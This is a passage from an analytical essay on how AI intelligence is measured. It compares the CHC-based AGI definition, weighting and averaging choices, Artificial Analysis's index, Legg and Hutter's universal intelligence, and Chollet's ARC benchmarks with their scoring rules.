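| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
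| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some of the points depend on pass marks. A model can earn the two points for science by getting the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at school. It can earn the two points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on a set of school word problems, provided it hasn't memorised them. Many other tasks have examples but no pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to use the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. This makes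 it harder for developers to tune a model to a fixed list of questions, but the result then depends on the examiner, which Binet most wanted to avoid.

The paper reports no human totals, and plenty of well-educated adults would probably fall short of 100%. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better, even among those who took it. If a lawyer had a 90% chance of full marks on each of the ten abilities, and the chances were independent, she would get full marks on all ten only about 35% of the time. Her real chances would be somewhat better, because people's abilities are positively correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. Because there is no norm group, GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't show how it would rank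 among people.

The total is also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used their table. Newer models would almost certainly score higher. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) counted matrix puzzles shown as images among the models' weaknesses, but GPT-5.6 does as well on those as on puzzles described in words.

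### How much depends on the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. Even the number of abilities was a choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, McGrew had listed 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and three kinds of bodily skill. The AGI definition leaves those five out because it is meant to measure the mind and not the body. It also splits one CHC ability, long-term storage and retrieval, into two. Here is what happens to GPT-5's total under other choices, using its published scores as percentages of each ability:

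| What counts | GPT-5's average |
|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 57% |
| Nine abilities, with storage and retrieval combined | 61% |
| Only the five areas that the WISC-V covers | 54% |
| All 16 on McGrew's list, with zero for the five bodily ones | 42% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 90% |

(For the WISC-V, general knowledge stands in for verbal comprehension. For the list of 16, both kinds of knowledge get 90% and both kinds of speed 30%.)

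GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the distance to 100%, which is what people want to know, does depend on the weights. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. They think ordinary engineering can supply everything still missing except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. If they're right, the 10 points for storage may be harder to get than the other 33 combined, and "halfway" is a poor measure of how much work is left. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

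### One zero

In an ordinary average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. A stricter alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scored zero in one area, so its geometric mean is zero.

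Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a new score on this point. General intelligence, Fourati argues, means being competent enough at everything, because a system is limited by its weakest essential part. The method uses a family of averages:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, and at p = −1 into the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati doesn't choose one value of p but takes the average over all of them from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati used a slightly different set of scores, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.)

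GPT-5's 24% score depends on an arbitrary number. A single zero would make the mean zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Nobody has measured whether GPT-5's memory storage is a millionth or a hundredth of a person's. The replacement gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. With one thousandth, the geometric mean would be about 31%, and with one billionth, about 8%. Replacing the zero with 1% would raise the main score from 24% to about 36%.

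The zero also depends on how one divides the abilities. If storage and retrieval count as a single ability, as they do on McGrew's list, GPT-5 scores 20% on it and has no zeros, and its geometric mean is 54%.

Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on the hard puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which were 18% for one version and about 10% for another, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set would have matched the ordinary average instead.

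Human amnesia shows a problem with both kinds of average. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on a Wechsler test. A geometric mean with a zero for storage would score his general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. But he needed others to look after him, and an ordinary average would hide that.

In *A bad definition of AGI*, a post from October 2025, one critic doubts that GPT-5 deserved its zero, because the graders switched off external tools for the memory tests but let it reason in writing before it answered. Tools and written reasoning both let a system use a strength to cover for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that searching stored documents or keeping everything in the model's current input doesn't amount to memory that lasts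 for weeks. A grader could test this by letting the system keep notes, explaining a new format for balance sheets, and asking for a balance sheet three weeks later. If the system got it right, it would have done what a well-educated adult would do, quite possibly also with notes. The critic is right that the rule on tools needs a better justification, but it is still useful to know what GPT-5 can't do without them.

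### A profile with no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in March 2026, gives a different list of ten faculties, based on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues had given speed a tenth of the total, but this list omits it because it depends partly on hardware.

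Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts lack solid comparisons with people. In their plan, testers give the system private tasks it can't have seen in training, and outsiders check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, which restores the norm group. For each faculty, the testers report the percentage of people the system beats. Because the faculties are reported separately, nobody has to decide how many points of reasoning make up for one of memory.

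They also want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a model with a good way of keeping notes could score well on memory. They accept this awkward consequence, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Even with a profile, it's easy to misread "human level". Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, and say that it matches at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but it's a different half each time. If people's scores follow normal curves and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only one adult in 11 is above the median on all ten, so the system would have an unusually even set of abilities. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only about one person in 11 on all ten at once.

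A profile also needs weights, because testers still have to combine many tasks into one score for each ability, such as memory or attention. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do this, and their paper shows profiles only for three imaginary systems. They think the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps, so a real profile will need new tests.

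### An index and what goes into it

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that ranks AI models, and it comes close to a pure case of a formative measure, like the cost of living. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October. The weights come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*:

| Area | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
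| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works on long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates tasks in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out steps of scientific research | 15% |
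| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without inventing things | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Opus scored higher on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%). Dropping FrontierCode and giving its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would have erased Opus's lead. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine benchmarks. As with chimpanzees and bonobos, but unlike GPT-4 and GPT-5, the top models each have their own strengths, so the weights help to decide which is the most "intelligent".

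Averaging the benchmarks also assumes that a point is worth the same on each. Most of the scores are percentages of tasks passed or questions answered, but AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that putting two scores on a scale from zero to one doesn't make a gain of 0.05 equally large on both. Reynolds also thinks that whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the purpose. For a lawyer, a model's skill at mathematics doesn't make up for an invented citation. The index may be a reasonable guide for someone who wants one model for everything, but a law firm should look at the separate scores and then run its own tests.

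Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks as models improve. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, because the best models already got nearly everything right. Such a test adds about the same amount to every leading model's total, so it can't distinguish between them. It also removed 30 of the 70 questions from the physics benchmark because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Makers of intelligence tests have similar reasons to avoid items that everybody passes.

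As a result, totals from different versions aren't comparable. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 in early September, and the later Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on version 5, but the lower score doesn't show that Google's models got worse. The company has launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one scale.

The change also made open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, seem further behind. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights weren't yet public. The best models that people could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

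A gap can widen this much without any change in the models. Suppose one model solves 95 questions out of 100 and another solves 92. Removing 80 easy questions that both solved leaves the first with 15 of the remaining 20, or 75%, and the second with 12, or 60%, so the gap grows from 3 percentage points to 15.

In the real index, two benchmarks that were new or revised in version 5 account for about 7 of the 12 points. Opus beat Kimi by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond and by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Neither benchmark is private, so the gap can't be explained by Kimi having practised on public questions and struggled with secret ones. The old tests may have been too easy to show the difference. Kimi scored highest of all the models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, so how far open models are behind depends on what people want them to do.

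### Is a map of people any use for machines?

Freiesleben thinks researchers should start from CHC when they build benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning. People who hear that a model "reasons" will take the word in its human sense, and starting from a theory of human abilities helps keep the technical meaning close to that sense. It also discourages researchers from testing only what they happen to have data for.

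In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first write down which tasks make up an ability and how it should relate to other abilities. Reasoning might consist of continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researchers then build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and predicts what it should. Next they combine the tasks into a score for reasoning, and check whether the scores of many models correlate as expected. If not, they have to change either the benchmarks or their initial description of the abilities. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning to make good ones.

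Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives a political reason to define general AI using psychologists' existing list of mental abilities. Psychologists drew it up before anyone had an AI model to sell, so a company can't quietly shorten it to fit its product. This is a good argument, but it doesn't protect the choice of tests and weights, which people make afterwards with AI in mind.

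The main argument against borrowing CHC is that it describes differences among people. The blog post *Continual Learning* concedes that CHC captures how test scores vary together, not why the abilities arise, but still calls it reasonable to build on. However, factor analysis misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree, as with the imagined species of identical animals. Nearly all adults can tell that they are talking to the same person they met this morning. A test for people doesn't need to check this, but a machine might get it wrong.

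Abilities that are separate in people may also depend on a single ability in a machine. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, and all 6 points it lost for working memory were on tasks that involved sounds or images. It lost another 6 points for visual processing and 4 for auditory processing. Many of the 7 points it lost for speed were also due to slow handling of images and sound. GPT-5 therefore lost points under four headings because of weak perception, and an engineer who improved its perception would seem to have improved four abilities. If a person did badly on a memory test because they couldn't see the pictures, the examiner would treat that as a problem with their eyesight, not their memory.

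Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, report that the early AGI researchers Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel dismissed any connection between their field and the general factor of intelligence testing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI will probably be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations not found in people. If so, human weaknesses will be a poor guide to a machine's.

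Freiesleben admits that CHC is a theory of human cognition and that a map of AI models' abilities may look different. The evidence so far suggests that it will. Ilić and Gignac, for instance, planned to measure four CHC abilities but couldn't find those four in their models' scores. Their benchmarks may have been at fault, as Freiesleben would suspect, but if researchers always blame the benchmarks, no result can count against applying CHC to AI models.

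One can also use CHC without believing that machines are built like people. Reynolds notes that it can organise the content of a battery so that the tasks aren't all of one familiar kind. It worked well as a checklist in 2025, when it drew attention to models that were excellent at mathematics but couldn't remember the previous day's conversation.

But a full score on a checklist wouldn't show that a system is generally intelligent. Reynolds explains that a general capability would account for a model's good results in many subjects, but skill at short tasks in familiar formats would account for them equally well. Adding an eleventh subject in the same format wouldn't help decide between these explanations. Testers would have to change the conditions, for instance by setting tasks that take weeks or require tools the model has never used.

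## Can intelligence be defined first and the test built afterwards?

Boring began with the tests and left the definition to be improved later. Some AI researchers have tried the opposite order, in which one first says what intelligence is and then builds a test for it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue for this order by comparing intelligence with randomness. Statisticians check whether a sequence of digits is random by running a set of tests on it. If "random" just meant passing those tests, somebody could design a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore want the strongest definition they can find, and accept that any practical test will only approximate it. (They are kinder to Boring than most, and call his definition "not as facetious as it first appears".)

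### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess.

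To turn this into a single score, they add up the agent's results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program.

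The weights are meant to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter justify this partly by noting that IQ tests also reward it, for example in number series questions, so the habits of test makers have already influenced the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

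The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. But nobody can calculate the exact score of any agent, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment.

### The choice of computer

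The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer with a fixed language. Changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, but each extra bit halves a task's weight in the formula. Suppose one machine needs 10 bits for a maze game and 20 for a card game, while another needs 20 for the maze and 10 for the cards. One agent is perfect at the maze and hopeless at cards, a second agent is the reverse, and they do equally well at everything else. With the first machine, the maze counts 1,024 times as much as the cards, so the maze player is rated more intelligent. Switching to the second machine reverses the ranking.

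Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's usual first move leads to no reward for ever, while any other first move leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI's score falls almost to 0, and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. A similar choice of machine can bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, close to the top of the scale. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

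These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, but excluding them would require a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. If we require a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings could change with the machine, though they also wrote that their measure didn't depend on "any subjective criteria". They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents. This may be right, but somebody still has to choose the machine, which has the same function as the weights in a battery of tests.

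Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, chose a reference machine and built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The test generates programs at random, and each program serves as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simpler environments count for more without anyone having to calculate K. The agent plays each environment for a fixed number of turns, and its AIQ is its average reward. Legg and Veness discard programs that run for too long, and reverse the rewards in half of the trials so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

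Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, with a practical approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter trials this agent lost the top place because it learned slowly, but the others kept their order. The length of the trial therefore affected which agent was rated the most intelligent. Colvin had feared a similar problem, that quick tests would underrate slow thinkers. Small changes to the machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness didn't try a completely different one.

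Legg and Veness's main evidence that their test works is that agents "expected to be more intelligent" scored higher. Binet had checked his tasks in much the same way, against existing opinions of the children. Legg and Veness also mention a related test on which people did no better than a simple learning program. They suspected that the test's environments suited algorithms better than people, and didn't conclude that the program was as intelligent as a person. This was surely reasonable, but they were judging the test by what they already believed about people.

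### How efficiently does it learn?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave up the idea of one scale for all possible minds. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the knowledge.

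Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest method that worked in practice would fail in the final evaluation. Prior knowledge and experience count only information that is relevant to the task. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and both start with a tenth of the information they need. If the first gains another 0.2 from practice and the second needs 0.5, the denominators are 0.3 and 0.6, and the first learner is twice as intelligent on that task.

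These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so Chollet's formula needs a reference machine too, and nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet is more open than Legg and Hutter about the choices behind his definition. He calls the values of tasks "subjective", limits the range to tasks that matter to humans, and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

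To test the idea, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the shape that appears most often. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, not language or general knowledge.

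The score is the share of puzzles solved, not a calculation of Chollet's formula. ARC is designed to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant by using unfamiliar puzzles with few examples. Similar scores can still hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found differences of more than a factor of 1,000 between systems with similar scores.

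IQ tests also influenced ARC. Its format is close to that of Raven's matrices, and Chollet checked that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle. He argued that a program able to solve ARC would be widely useful, partly because people's scores on similar IQ tests predict success elsewhere. But nobody had yet shown what ARC scores predict, which he listed as a weakness.

### Three versions of ARC

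ARC lasted for several years, but its makers have since replaced it twice. The early figures here come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the series' history.

| Version | What the solver does | Early best score | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Solves grid puzzles that take people about 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | Nearly solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Solves longer puzzles that take people about five minutes | 24% (2025) | 91% (December 2026) |
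| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) |

Faisal reports that the 91% comes from the winner of a public contest. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) credits GPT-6.2 Astra with the first perfect score on version 3.

Version 2, the first replacement, mostly corrected the test. It kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. The winner of the 2020 contest had searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, which has little to do with what Chollet meant by learning. Developers of later models could instead get around the novelty of the puzzles by generating millions of similar ones and training on them. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with both early versions. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on puzzles,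 its written reasoning matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, though not that it had seen the answers. *PotARCin* (2026) looks for another weakness in high scores on version 1 by testing whether a solver can apply the rule it has found to closely related cases.

The second replacement changed more, because the player now has to find out even the goal of each game. The makers of version 3 score each level by comparing the number of moves the AI made with a human baseline:

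level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, because the score squares the ratio of the person's moves to the AI's. Without squaring, it would score 50%, which the foundation thought too generous. Later levels also count for more. Only moves in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. None of these scoring rules follows from Chollet's definition.

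In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median of the people who finished the level, which makes the result more impressive than it sounds. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means at least two people out of ten finished each one, not that an average person could finish them all.

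Efficiency also depends on what one counts. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of 55 games. The testers paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. So Astra needed fewer moves but roughly 20 times as much money. Legg and Hutter wouldn't count this against its intelligence. They argue that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula counts relevant information, including any useful knowledge Astra picked up in training, instead of money or computing power. Nobody knows how much Astra picked up, so the result doesn't show that it learns more efficiently, in Chollet's sense, than people do.

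Astra's other score, 62.7%, came from a standard set-up in which it keeps only its own visible notes. The set-up behind the 99.9% also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. In the spring the testers planned to publish official scores without special software, but they now report both. Most of the improvement came from the model, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the set-up that preserves hidden reasoning for the near-perfect result. Even the lower score is far above the 0.43% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports for GPT-5.5.

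Version 3 improved the test and, in one respect, brought it closer to Chollet's original definition. In 2019 he had already complained that ARC was too static and suggested an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a solver needed. But he had also presented ARC as a test of general fluid intelligence, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". This narrower account of what the old scores meant came after models began to do well.

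A finite test also can't show that a system meets the foundation's standard for AGI, because the standard requires the system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation uses the series to measure the gap between current AI and this standard, and calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". Each new version tests something that models still can't do, so low early scores are to be expected and don't show how far models are behind people overall. The foundation warned at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was being consistent when it declined to call Astra an AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also found the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Aguilera Briones raises the related worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of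 puzzle.

The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Many people would fail these, whereas the earlier versions used tasks that people were supposed to find easy. Adopting them would be a much clearer change of standard than the move from puzzles to games.

Still, because Chollet and his colleagues started with a definition, they could say that a high score on version 1 no longer showed intelligence as they had defined it, and point to training on similar puzzles as the reason. Boring's definition doesn't allow this objection, because it treats any gain in score from practice as a gain in intelligence.

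### New goals and old knowledge

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, want one definition that works for both people and machines. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. "Maximal" refers to the best a person can do, not how much thinking the person usually does. For machines, they replace perception and thought with computational algorithms. They think Legg and Hutter should have required the goals to be new, and that Chollet's definition is too narrow because learning is only one part of intelligence.

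Novelty separates intelligence from achievement, so the same puzzle can test intelligence in one person and achievement in another who has spent months on similar puzzles. To apply the definition, an examiner has to know the test-taker's history as well as the test. This is hard with people and much harder with a model whose training data is secret.

The definition also fits some established tests badly. Gignac and Szodorai use a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous" to illustrate objective scoring, but people usually know what the word means because they have met it before. Gignac and Szodorai could reply that the question is new even if the word isn't. But by that standard a history exam is also new, and the definition no longer separates intelligence from achievement.

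Their verdict that AI had shown more evidence of achievement than of intelligence dates from early 2024. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the kind of test they wanted, because its official games are hidden from developers and have objective scores. Astra's result is therefore evidence of intelligence by their standard, and their verdict on earlier models doesn't automatically apply to it.

For measurement, Gignac and Szodorai offer a second definition, the "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring", which means scoring against answers that experts agree are correct. This is close to Boring's capacity to do well in an intelligence test. It improves on his version by ruling out leaked tests and ordinary school exams, but it doesn't specify which new tasks should be on the test or how much each should count. It also excludes some of the best evidence, such as AI's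 disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which clearly fits their first definition but not their second, because an open problem in mathematics isn't a standardised task.
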